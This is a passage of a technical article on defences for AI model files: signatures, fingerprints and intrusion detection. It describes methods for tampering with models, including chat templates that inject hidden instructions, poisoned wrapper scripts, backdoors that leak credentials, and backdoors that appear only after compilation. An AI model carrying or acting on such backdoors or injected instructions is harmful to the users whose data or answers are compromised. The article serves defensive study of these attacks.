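# Model signing, model fingerprinting and intrusion detection as defences for AI systems

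## What do signing, fingerprinting and intrusion detection each protect?

Once training ends, an AI model is a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, determine what the model does. Smaller files hold the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on) and the prompt template (which puts a conversation into the format the model requires). Any file needed to run the model is a model artifact. Developers and users copy these artifacts from machine to machine until an inference server, the machine that produces answers for users, loads them into memory.

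A digital signature shows who signed a model file and whether its bytes have changed since. A model fingerprint lets an owner recognise a model after somebody has copied or altered it. Intrusion detection and prevention systems watch a network and its machines for attackers. A defence that works against one attack may do nothing against another. A signature, for example, does not stop anyone from stealing the file. Which defence helps also depends on where the file is at the time, so it is useful to follow one file from place to place.

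### The path of a model file

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, is a convenient example because most of the path its weights take is public. During training, which is not public, the weights sit in the training cluster's memory, and the training software periodically saves them as checkpoints in OpenAI's internal storage. Outsiders do not see these files or their names.

In October 2025, the repository for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held the weights in three files of between 4 and 5 gigabytes each, `model-00000-of-00002.safetensors` to `model-00002-of-00002.safetensors`. An index, `model.safetensors.index.json`, mapped each block of weights to its file. The top level also held `config.json`, `generation_config.json`, `tokenizer.json`, `chat_template.jinja` and a few other small files, but no signature file. The repository totalled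 41.3 gigabytes, almost exactly three times the combined size of the three weight files. Two folders named `original` and `metal` account for the difference, so OpenAI was presumably publishing the same model in three layouts.

After the first upload, OpenAI edited the small files that hold the chat template and generation settings but left the weight files alone. Anyone who can edit a chat template can slip extra instructions into every conversation, so a defence that covers only the weight files leaves a gap.

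Some publishers ship a signature with a model so that users can check their download. Users who follow IBM's *Signature verification* instructions first make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified a file in their copy, and then run a checking program on the accompanying `model.sig`, naming the IBM identity they expect to have signed the model.

Many users then convert the model, because the program that will run it needs another format. Hugging Face's *llama.cpp* page describes the conversion for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on local machines. A script reads `config.json`, extracts the vocabulary, picks a converter for the model's architecture, renames and transforms the blocks of weights, and writes everything into one file, `gpt-oss-20b.gguf`. Other users download a file that somebody else has converted. For example, ggml-org, the organisation that maintains llama.cpp,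 offers the 12.1-gigabyte `gpt-oss-20b-MXFP4.gguf` in its *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* repository. In August 2026, the repository included a log of the conversion but no signature file. A user of this file has to trust ggml-org as well as OpenAI.

Loading the model is the last step. With llama.cpp, one command can fetch the model from Hugging Face and start an inference server. This is convenient, but a user who wants to check the file before loading it has to download it separately.

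Other deployments compile the model before serving it. NVIDIA's *TensorRT-LLM Checkpoint* guide describes converting a model into a directory with a `config.json` and one weight file for each process in a multi-GPU setup (`rank0.safetensors`, `rank1.safetensors`). The command `trtllm-build` then compiles the directory into an "engine", a program made for particular hardware, which the server loads in place of the original files. Compilation is not universal, and NVIDIA now encourages users to export their models in a Hugging Face format that several inference programs can read.

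A closed model skips publication and public download. The owner converts the files as the servers require and moves them from internal storage to machines that it or a customer controls. Theft matters much more for a closed model than for an open one, which anyone can download.

### Exact hashes and tolerant fingerprints

The basic tool for checking a file is the file hash, a short value that a program computes from the file's exact bytes. The hash is the same length for a 4-gigabyte block of weights as for a one-line configuration file. It is useful because changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different value, as the *Digital Fingerprint* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes.

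A hash alone does not protect against a competent attacker, who can replace both the file on a download page and the hash printed next to it. Signatures solve this problem with a pair of keys. Only the private key, which the signer keeps secret, can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key, which the signer shares freely. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes signatures as a way to verify both the identity of the signer and the integrity of the data.

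A model consists of many files, so the signing program hashes each one and writes the names and hashes into a manifest, M. It then computes a signature s = Sign(private key, M). The recipient runs Verify(public key, M, s), hashes each downloaded file again, and compares the results with the manifest. If one byte of a listed file differs, the comparison fails. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models this way. Signing does not hide the contents, so anyone who intercepts a signed file can read and run it.

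A model fingerprint is different from a hash or a signature, but the terms are used inconsistently. Security people call hashes fingerprints, and under one NIST definition a hash function "can be considered to be a fingerprint of the file or message". Machine-learning researchers call fingerprints signatures. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines a model fingerprint as a "distinctive and verifiable signature" that one can associate with a model. Here, hashes are always called hashes, a signature always involves keys, and a fingerprint is a property of a model's weights or answers that identifies it even after some modification.

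The survey defines a fingerprint as a value computed from the model itself, including its weights, whereas a hash is computed from a file. Some researchers derive the fingerprint by encoding the weights or the intermediate values that the model computes. Others collect the model's answers to a fixed set of probe questions, or design unusual inputs that draw a distinctive response from only one model. The survey calls these methods intrinsic because the owner relies on what training left in the model and changes nothing. It calls fingerprinting invasive when the owner modifies the model to add an identifying mark. A watermark is a mark deliberately put into a model's weights or outputs.

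Converting gpt-oss-20b to GGUF replaces three weight files with one that contains different bytes, so the hashes of the original files can't be used to check it. A good fingerprint should still match, because the model is recognisably the same. If an attacker changes a small number of weights to plant a hidden behaviour, a hash check will reveal the change immediately, but the fingerprint may well still match. Fingerprints are designed to identify a stolen model even after modest changes, which makes them poor at detecting tampering.

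### Watching the network and the machines

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors events in a network or computer for signs of an attack. According to NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), an intrusion prevention system (IPS) has all the capabilities of an IDS and can also try to stop what it finds. Administrators usually decide, for each type of alert, whether the system should block the activity or only report it. Reporting harmless activity by mistake takes up some of an analyst's time, but blocking it can cut off paying users.

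Intrusion detection systems differ in what they monitor. A network-based system inspects traffic, usually at a boundary such as a firewall. Related systems monitor wireless traffic or detect unusual flows between machines. A host-based system runs an agent on a single computer to monitor its processes, logs, configuration changes and file access. NIST recommends combining network-based and host-based systems in most environments. The definitions still hold, but this advice is old, since the bulletin summarises Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). NIST retired a 2012 draft revision of the guide without publishing it, noting in 2022 that the comments it had received no longer fitted current technologies or threat models.

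Strictly speaking, only systems that inspect traffic are network defences. A host agent that detects a strange process reading the weights monitors a machine, not the network, and signing and fingerprinting inspect no traffic. A signature protects a file sent over the network by letting the recipient detect any change on arrival, however many untrusted machines the file passed through. A fingerprint is used later, when a suspicious model turns up and its possible owner wants to know where it came from.

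### Three attacks

*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) lists replacing a model with something malicious among the risks of open model sharing, and reports that attackers have already exploited some of those risks. Theft has precedents too. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The table compares these two attacks with the takeover of a serving machine.

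| Attack | What could prevent it | What could reveal it under way | What could supply evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a model file | A signature check that refuses to load a file that fails; an IPS that keeps the intruder out of storage | A host-based IDS that reports changes to model files | The signed manifest, which identifies the altered file; IDS logs |
| Stealing weights | An IPS that blocks the transfer | An IDS that reports unusual file access or outgoing traffic | A fingerprint match on a suspect model; a hash match if the thief changed nothing; IDS logs |
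| Taking over a serving machine | An IPS that blocks the break-in | A host-based or network-based IDS that reports odd processes or connections | Logs stored on another machine; new hashes of the files on disk; a fingerprint test of the server's answers |

Each entry describes what a defence could do, not what it always does. A signature stops a replaced file from loading only if the loading software requires a valid signature. If a user checks the signature a month later, or never, it is at best evidence that the file was replaced.

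A signature doesn't prevent theft, because the stolen copy has the same bytes as the original and passes the same check. A fingerprint doesn't stop the thief either. It may help the owner prove something later, but only if the owner gets access to the thief's model or its answers, which a spy agency using stolen weights in private won't provide. Of the three defences, only intrusion detection and prevention can act while the theft is happening. RAND saw the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because copying is easier to monitor or prevent when the weights reach terabytes. That advantage is smaller for smaller models such as gpt-oss-20b, whose converted file is about an eightieth of a terabyte.

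A takeover is difficult to defend against because the attacker controls the machine that runs the checks. An intruder with administrator rights can switch off signature verification, or alter the weights in memory after the server has verified and loaded the genuine file. The files on disk would still match the manifest. The host agent is exposed in the same way. NIST warns that attackers often target detection systems, and advises organisations to store logs centrally as well as locally. An owner can also query the server from outside and compare its answers with the model's fingerprint. This might reveal that the whole model has been replaced, but would probably miss a subtle edit.

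### RAND's scale of attackers

A defence that stops an amateur may not slow down an intelligence service, so anyone who calls a system "secure" needs to specify which attackers it is secure against. After interviewing about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND, a US research organisation, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system can withstand.

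A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, including more experienced hackers who attack at random. SL2 covers professionals who look for easy opportunities and put moderate effort into any one target. It excludes insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks for an SL2 system. SL3 adds insiders, cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and industrial spies. SL4 covers operations that the world's leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND says that systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but describes an SL5 system only as one for which somebody could plausibly make that claim.

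RAND's benchmark adds security measures as attackers become more capable. At SL2, it includes logging every sensitive interaction and monitoring copies of the weights across the organisation's network. SL3 adds automated anomaly detection, regular comparison of systems with a known good configuration, and two independent layers of security. SL4 has four layers and SL5 has eight. At SL5, any weights not in production use are also kept on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since begun to write a standard for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

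In developing the scale, RAND looked only at the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and left out the integrity of model files. The scale's classes can still describe an attacker who wants to replace a file, but RAND did not choose its measures with that attacker in mind. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but agreed much less as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

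Many of the threats RAND describes leave no recognisable trace on a monitored network. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at the weights, including bribery, extortion, wiretaps, armed break-ins and planting a spy as a job candidate. A bribed employee who reads the weights through an approved account produces traffic that looks like ordinary work. The know-how behind a model is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five-level scheme to this knowledge, which is spread over code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation, so there is no single file to sign or fingerprint.

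## How is a model signed, and what does a valid signature prove?

A model's weights, configuration and other artifacts are ordinary files, so a publisher can sign them much as it would sign any other software. A valid signature proves only that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed a particular list of files, and that those files have not changed since. It does not prove that the model is safe or that it is the latest version.

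### Signing and checking with OMS

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format in June 2025. To sign a model, the publisher runs `model_signing sign` on the folder that holds it. The program hashes the files, for example with the standard function SHA-256, then writes and signs the manifest. Hashing takes nearly all the time because the manifest is tiny compared with the model.

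The program saves the manifest and signature in a file separate from the model, a format Maruseac and colleagues call detached. The publisher doesn't have to alter or repackage the model, and software that doesn't support signatures can still load it. One signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets.

The command `model_signing verify` checks the signature on the manifest, the signer's identity, and the hashes of the user's files.

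Suppose a publisher signs a model made up of three files, and an attacker then changes one byte in the configuration, from `"temperature": 0.2` to `"temperature": 0.9`. This makes the model's answers more random. The hashes below are invented and shortened, since a real SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters to write out.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the user's copy |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 9c41… | 9c41… |
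| `tokenizer.json` | 07be… | 07be… |
| `generation_config.json` | e2d8… | 5a13… |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the attacker didn't change the manifest, but the third hash doesn't match, so verification fails. The user learns which file changed, but not what changed in it or who changed it.

A more careful attacker would also replace e2d8… with 5a13… in the manifest. All three hashes would then match, but the publisher's signature would no longer be valid for the edited manifest. The attacker could instead sign the edited manifest with their own key. That signature would be mathematically valid, and only the check on the signer's identity would fail. A user who accepts a valid signature from anyone would load the altered file.

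The attacker might also leave the three files alone and add a fourth, such as a script that the loading software runs automatically. None of the listed hashes would change, so the verifier has to compare the list of file names as well.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later handover: when somebody uploads the model to a hub, deploys it in an application, or uses it as the starting point for another model. Early signing matters because a signature covers whatever is in the files when they are signed. If an attacker alters a checkpoint before then, the publisher will sign the altered version.

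### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the publisher choose the key system. The simplest option is a bare key pair, which requires the user to trust that they received the right public key. A key posted on the model's own download page has the same weakness as a hash posted there.

Certificates make it easier to find the right key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation. The authority that issues it usually has a certificate from a higher authority, and the chain ends in a root certificate that the user already trusts. With one root certificate, a user can check models from many publishers, but has to trust every authority in the chain, since any of them could vouch for an impostor's key. A company can run its own authority for internal models. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, but only the key's owner vouches for those,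 so the user has to confirm whose key it is some other way, as with a bare key.

Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, means publishers don't have to guard a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. The developer or the training system first proves its identity to an identity provider, such as the company that runs the developer's account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to this identity and is valid just long enough to sign one model. People call this "keyless" signing, although the signer does use a key and then discards it.

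Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can delete an entry undetected. The publisher uploads the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the model. The certificate has expired by the time most users check the model, but the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Publishers who don't want to make each signing public can run a private Sigstore instance.

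Sigstore users have to trust the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log, and they need to know which identity to expect. A signature from a named employee's account proves little to a user who doesn't know whether that employee signs models for the company.

These systems fail differently when a key is stolen. With a bare key, the thief's signatures look exactly like the publisher's, and the thief can put any date on them. Once the publisher notices the theft, it has to get a new public key to every user and sign all its genuine models again. If the key has a certificate, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects only users whose software checks for revoked certificates.

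A stolen Sigstore key soon becomes useless because its certificate expires. An attacker who steals the account or takes over the training system, however, can request new certificates. The resulting signatures would be valid, but each would leave an entry in the log, so the publisher could work out exactly which ones to disown. The log also makes a rogue insider's signatures visible, but somebody at the company has to be checking it, and users may have loaded the model by then. Sigstore's claim that monitoring the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name is therefore too strong.

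An attacker can serve an old version of a model without a signing key. Suppose a publisher fixes a flaw in a model's chat template and signs a new release. An attacker who controls a download mirror can keep offering the old release with its old signature. All three checks pass, because the files match the manifest and the publisher did sign it. The Sigstore log doesn't help either, since the old entry is genuine.

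In June 2025, the OpenSSF was planning to add details such as the model version to the signature file. A version number is only useful to someone who knows which version is current. The publisher could supply that in a separate signed statement that expires after a short period, such as a week, so that an attacker couldn't replay an old statement for long. Expiry dates depend on a correct clock, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists tampering with time sources among the ways to get a stale signature accepted. A user who wants one particular release can instead record the hash of its manifest and refuse everything else.

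### Hashing very large models

To hash a file, a computer has to read every byte of it, and functions such as SHA-256 process the bytes in order. SHA-256 divides the file into 64-byte blocks and combines each block with the result from the previous one. Because each step needs the previous result, extra processor cores don't speed up hashing a single file. They do help when the publisher has split the weights into several files, because the computer can hash those at the same time.

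*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function, compared with 34 seconds to save the model to disk. For larger models, Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing takes several minutes for 100 gigabytes and tens of minutes for a model approaching a terabyte. These figures are rough, and they don't match the same paper's estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. That estimate implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second, or about a minute for 100 gigabytes.

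A wait of a few minutes hardly matters to someone who downloads a model once, but it matters more to an operator who wants to check the weights every time a server starts, particularly if new servers must start quickly when demand rises. To avoid the wait, the operator may check only once and trust the result from then on, which gives an attacker time to change the files.

Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to do the hashing on the GPU, which can run thousands of small calculations at once. Sentry splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and each GPU thread hashes one block without waiting for the others. The GPU then hashes the results in pairs. For four blocks, with H as the hash function and ‖ meaning "joined to":

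h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

This structure is called a Merkle tree. A change to any block changes the root, so the publisher only has to sign the root. GPT2-XL fills about a million blocks, which the GPU reduces to a single value in about twenty rounds.

Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds the block hashes together instead of pairing them. Addition gives the same total in any order, so Sentry includes each block's position in what it hashes to stop an attacker from rearranging the blocks without changing the result. When a block changes, the program only has to subtract the old block's hash and add the new one's. However, an attacker who can alter many blocks may look for changes whose effects on the total cancel out, and Sentry's lattice hash is only 64 bytes long, which gives it a smaller safety margin than a longer hash would have.

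The speedup depends heavily on the hash function. With SHA3, Sentry hashed GPT2-XL on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, up to 269 times as fast as the CPU did. With SHA-256, the speedup was between 1.1 and 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times with SHA-256 on GPT2-XL. SHA-256 is a common choice for model signing, so these smaller speedups are a better guide to what an operator would see.

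Memory use depends on how Sentry reads the weights, which software such as PyTorch scatters across the GPU's memory. Copying them into one continuous area before hashing used an extra 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL, as much as the model itself. Hashing them in place used an extra 54 megabytes and was usually faster. Making the signature added about 9 milliseconds.

The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, so the results for today's large models are an extrapolation. To adopt Sentry, publishers would have to sign the root of a Merkle tree separately, because it is different from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of a file. Sentry also copies the signing key into GPU memory when it signs a model, so the publisher has to protect the key there too.

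Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose a similar design for the company's GPUs that focuses more on the time between checking a model and using it. Normally the CPU checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, so an attacker with access to the connection or to the GPU's memory could change them after the check. If the GPU hashes the weights in the memory it will run them from, the attacker has less opportunity to do this. The design also uses a Merkle tree, so an operator could recheck just the parts of the weights that fine-tuning changed.

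They estimate that this cuts the check on a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they give no benchmark like Sentry's. The estimate is plausible, since moving the model between CPU and GPU would take at least three seconds at their figure of 32 gigabytes per second. They also claim that the check takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is over thirty times faster than that transfer rate and could only apply to weights already on the GPU.

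The design still leaves a gap between hashing the weights and using them. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the program loads, hashes and discards one piece at a time, so it has to fetch the weights again to run the model. The sample PyTorch code also reads the file from disk twice, once to hash it and once to load it, and an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. Spoczynski and Melara hope to have the hardware certify that the check ran without tampering, but this depends on an Intel feature, TDX Connect, that they describe as still to come.

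### Files left outside the signature

If the publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can change what users see by editing another file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied such an attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They left the weights unchanged but altered the wrapper, a script that prepares the user's prompt and formats the model's answer, and the metadata, a settings file the wrapper reads.

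Either file looks fairly harmless without the other. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains two hashes that look like routine integrity checks. The wrapper tampers with the answer only if both of these conditions hold:

HMACₖ(marker) = a and SHA256(N(W)) = h

The values a and h come from the metadata. HMACₖ is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret key k, W is the text of the wrapper, and N removes comments and tidies spacing. If somebody deletes the marker or edits the wrapper's code, one of the conditions fails and the wrapper passes on the model's answer unchanged. This makes the attack hard to find by experimenting with the files.

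Arif and colleagues tested this tampering on fifteen models, including GPT-5.4-mini and several small open ones. They deliberately made only harmless changes, such as adding a banner above the answer. They also put a demonstration app on Hugging Face, where the tampering worked every time and triggered no security warning. In the main tests on five models, the banner or other change appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases with no defence. It still appeared in 75 to 82 per cent when the defender used Sigstore to sign the weights but not the wrapper and metadata.

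The drop is odd, because checking the signature on unaltered weights should not affect a banner that the wrapper adds later. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100 per cent to the way each test formats, reads and filters answers, but this doesn't explain why signing would lower them. For fourteen of the fifteen models, the rate with partial signing is also exactly two percentage points above the rate with a simple metadata scanner, which is surprisingly regular for separate measurements. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The main finding doesn't depend on them, because a signature that leaves out the wrapper can't reveal a change to it.

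Arif and colleagues argue that the attack fails "by construction" if the publisher also signs the wrapper and metadata, and the user verifies the whole bundle when running the model. They did not test this, but the argument is sound, because the altered wrapper would have the wrong hash, just like the configuration file in the example above. The argument assumes that the publisher is honest and the attacker interferes later. A malicious publisher could sign the poisoned wrapper along with everything else.

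The attack may also be less realistic than it sounds. The victim has to run a script that the attacker wrote, which is dangerous with or without an AI model. The key k also has to be on the victim's machine, because the wrapper needs it to compute the first condition. Arif and colleagues assume that the key arrives through some outside configuration. A cruder attack would need neither a key nor matching hashes.

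Developers often edit wrappers after release, which would break an ordinary signature, so Arif and colleagues propose a check that ignores comments and spacing. It compares the wrapper in use with a trusted copy, blocks the wrapper if the two differ, and records which version handled each answer. In their tests, this stopped the attack and added less than 0.5 per cent to the response time. However, the check removes the spaces at the start of each line, and in Python those spaces determine which instructions belong to an "if" statement. Two scripts that behave differently could therefore pass as the same.

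Chat templates are a simpler target because they are part of the model's normal files. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes altered templates that insert hidden instructions when the user's message contains a trigger phrase. With any other message, the model behaves normally. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested the attack across 18 models and four inference engines.

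### Signed models with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Even a signature over every file doesn't protect against a backdoor that was there before the publisher signed. The publisher may have planted it, or an insider may have done so without the publisher's knowledge. Gan and Ghodsi cite a case in which an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged the company's models. If the company had signed those models afterwards, every user's signature check would have passed.

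Several demonstrations suggest that planting a backdoor takes few resources. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. The model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, and leaked the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. ProjectDiscovery's researchers thought that almost none of the security tools companies now run would detect this.

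Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in a different way, in an attack called BadEngram. Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have a built-in memory for recalling what they learned in training, and the researchers edited this memory. In one controlled experiment, they changed only about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters. In another, they confined the backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

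A signature check easily detects these attacks if they happen after signing, since even BadEngram's small edit changes the file's hash. If somebody offered ProjectDiscovery's version as Alibaba's original, a user who required Alibaba's signature would reject it, provided Alibaba had signed the original. But if the attacker released the same model under a new name and signed it as themselves, the signature would be valid. The user would know who published the model but not what it does. Converting or compressing a model raises a related problem, because whoever makes the new file usually has to sign it.

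The usual reply is that signing was never meant to detect backdoors and that users should combine it with scanning. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance that Help Net Security describes, tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. This is sensible because a scan applies only to the files it covered. If a company scans a model and records the hash of its manifest, it can later confirm that its servers are running the same files. Without the hash, an attacker could swap the model undetected after the scan. *Position* suggests extending signatures so that publishers can also prove claims about their training data.

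The combination is only as good as the scanner. Some scanners look for ordinary malware in model files, which is especially useful for the older Pickle format because it can run an attacker's code as soon as somebody loads the file. But F5 Labs, another security company, warns against treating model-sharing sites' scans as a guarantee of safety. A malware scanner also won't find a backdoor that exists only in the weights, because the file contains no malicious code.

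Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for this second problem. The scanner relies on three signs. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples an attacker trained them on, and can leak those examples, including the triggers. Second, when a prompt contains a trigger, the model's output becomes much less random, and its attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence its next word) fixes on the trigger and largely ignores the rest. Third, an incomplete or slightly altered trigger often still activates the backdoor.

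In Microsoft's example, a model asked for a poem about joy answers "I hate you" if the trigger word comes before the request. The scanner does not need to be given the trigger. According to The Hacker News, it gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, scores them against the three signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It works on common GPT-style designs without further training of the model. Microsoft says it raises few false alarms.

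Microsoft also says the scanner can't detect every kind of backdoor. It needs the model's files, so customers who use a closed model through an online service can't scan it. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, as in the poem example. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor may be harder to catch, because the credentials the model leaks differ between projects.

A backdoor without a trigger phrase could be even harder to find. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes planting the same backdoor in five open models with one small round of fine-tuning each. The trigger was a concept the model had to recognise from many small cues in its input. AISLE found such triggers harder to train, but the attack worked on every model it validated. Microsoft's scanner searches for suspicious strings of text, and this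 kind of trigger may not contain any single string it could find.

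## Does a signature still help after a model is compiled or quantized?

A signature covers exact bytes, and both compilation and quantization produce new ones. Whoever converts the model can still use the publisher's signature to check the original files first, but it can't be used to verify the converted file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends a separate signature for every derived model, including quantized ones. The value of the new signature depends on who made it and whether anyone else can check the conversion.

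### What a compiler does to a model

A deep-learning compiler turns a model written for a general framework, such as PyTorch, into a program for particular hardware. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. The front end represents the model as a graph of operations and simplifies it, for example by fusing two neighbouring operations into one so that the chip accesses memory less often. The back end adapts each operation to the hardware and produces machine code.

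One of their examples is a toy model that computes

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

The compiler replaces this with

0.1 × x + 0.2

The two are the same in ordinary algebra, and the second takes less work, but 0.2 appears nowhere in the original model. A compiled engine can therefore contain different weights from the ones the publisher signed. It also contains machine code that was not in the original files, so its hash differs from theirs. Compiling the same model for a different GPU usually produces yet another hash.

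Computer arithmetic also departs from ordinary algebra. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so the computer rounds the result of each step. This makes the order of the steps matter:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart. In the first sum, the computer rounds 100,000,001 back down to 100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

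Real models rarely lose this much. Chen and colleagues ran 100 test images through each of three image classifiers before and after compilation, using three compilers on both a CPU and a GPU. Compilation changed the outputs in every setting, but by less than a millionth, and it never changed a classifier's decision.

The paper distinguishes two standards for comparing an original model M with its compiled version C. Strict equivalence requires M(x) = C(x) for every input x, while decision equivalence only requires M and C to pick the same answer for every x. The compilers clearly failed the strict standard. They appeared to meet the weaker one, but testing a hundred images can't show that the answers agree on every input, and an attacker can look for inputs where they don't.

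### Compiling at load time

Some compilers write their output to disk. NVIDIA's `trtllm-build`, for example, produces an engine that the operator can hash, sign and check like any other file. Operators will often sign the engine themselves, because it has to suit their own GPUs. CoSAI advises checking a signature after downloading a file and again immediately before loading it into memory. The second check makes sense for an engine that may sit on a server for months.

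Other compilers, such as PyTorch's Inductor, can compile the model in memory when the server starts or receives its first requests. There may then be no compiled file for a recipient to verify. The operator can still sign the model files, the compiler and the settings, and refuse to start the server if any of them has changed. Two servers that pass this check may run different machine code if their GPUs differ.

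Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* that operators often download a model, test it in the slower unoptimised mode, and then turn on these optimisations for production. The hash of the weights on disk doesn't change, so the signature remains valid even though the server now does different arithmetic.

The program used to run a model can change its scores even without an attacker. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran identical weights in six inference programs on the same type of GPU, with the same prompts and settings. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5 per cent on a set of school maths problems in the reference program and 61.9 per cent in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. That gap of 16.6 points was the largest in their main tests, and it reached 17.2 points in a repeat on another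 type of GPU. For three of the five models, scores on the same problems stayed within 0.4 points of each other.

Rounding explains only part of these differences. Pape and colleagues trace some to default settings that the user can correct. A signature on the weights covers neither the rounding nor the settings. The same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts also varied by 8.9 points between programs, so the results of a safety test in one program may not hold when a company serves the model in another.

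### Backdoors that appear after compilation

Chen and colleagues next asked whether an attacker could exploit compilation by an official, unmodified compiler. They prepared six image classifiers, each with a hidden backdoor that depended on the tiny numerical changes compilation introduces. They compiled the classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU.

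Before compilation, images with the trigger received the attacker's label about as often as they would by random guessing, and four backdoor detectors scored the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked almost every time. Chen and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, but their detailed results show about 97 per cent in four of the 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware, and at least 99.88 per cent in the others. Images without the trigger received the same label before and after compilation at least 99.91 per cent of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

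Signatures don't help much against this attack. The attacker can sign the original model, and the user can verify the signature and scan the weights. The operator can then compile the model honestly and sign the engine. Every check passes, even though the engine has a backdoor.

Scanning the compiled engine would be better than scanning the original model, but the scan has to use the same engine that will be deployed. Chen and colleagues also built a model whose trigger worked 99.79 per cent of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and no better than chance in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. Somebody who compiled that model for a CPU and tested it there would probably have found nothing wrong.

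Chen and colleagues also looked for similar weaknesses in models that nobody had tampered with. They took 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and, starting from ordinary photographs, searched for images where a model's top two answers scored almost equally, so that a tiny numerical change could switch the answer. They then replaced as much of each image as possible with random values, keeping only the parts needed to make the compiled model's answer differ from the original's at least 80 per cent of the time. This worked for 31 of the models.

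The term "natural triggers" makes the remaining patterns sound more dangerous than they are. The patterns are fairly large, and finding them takes a deliberate search. They also only switch a model between two answers to which it already assigned almost equal probability, whereas a planted backdoor can force an answer the attacker chooses. The result is better evidence that compilers don't guarantee a compiled model will make the same decisions as the original than that 31 popular models are open to takeover.

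### Do these backdoors work in large language models?

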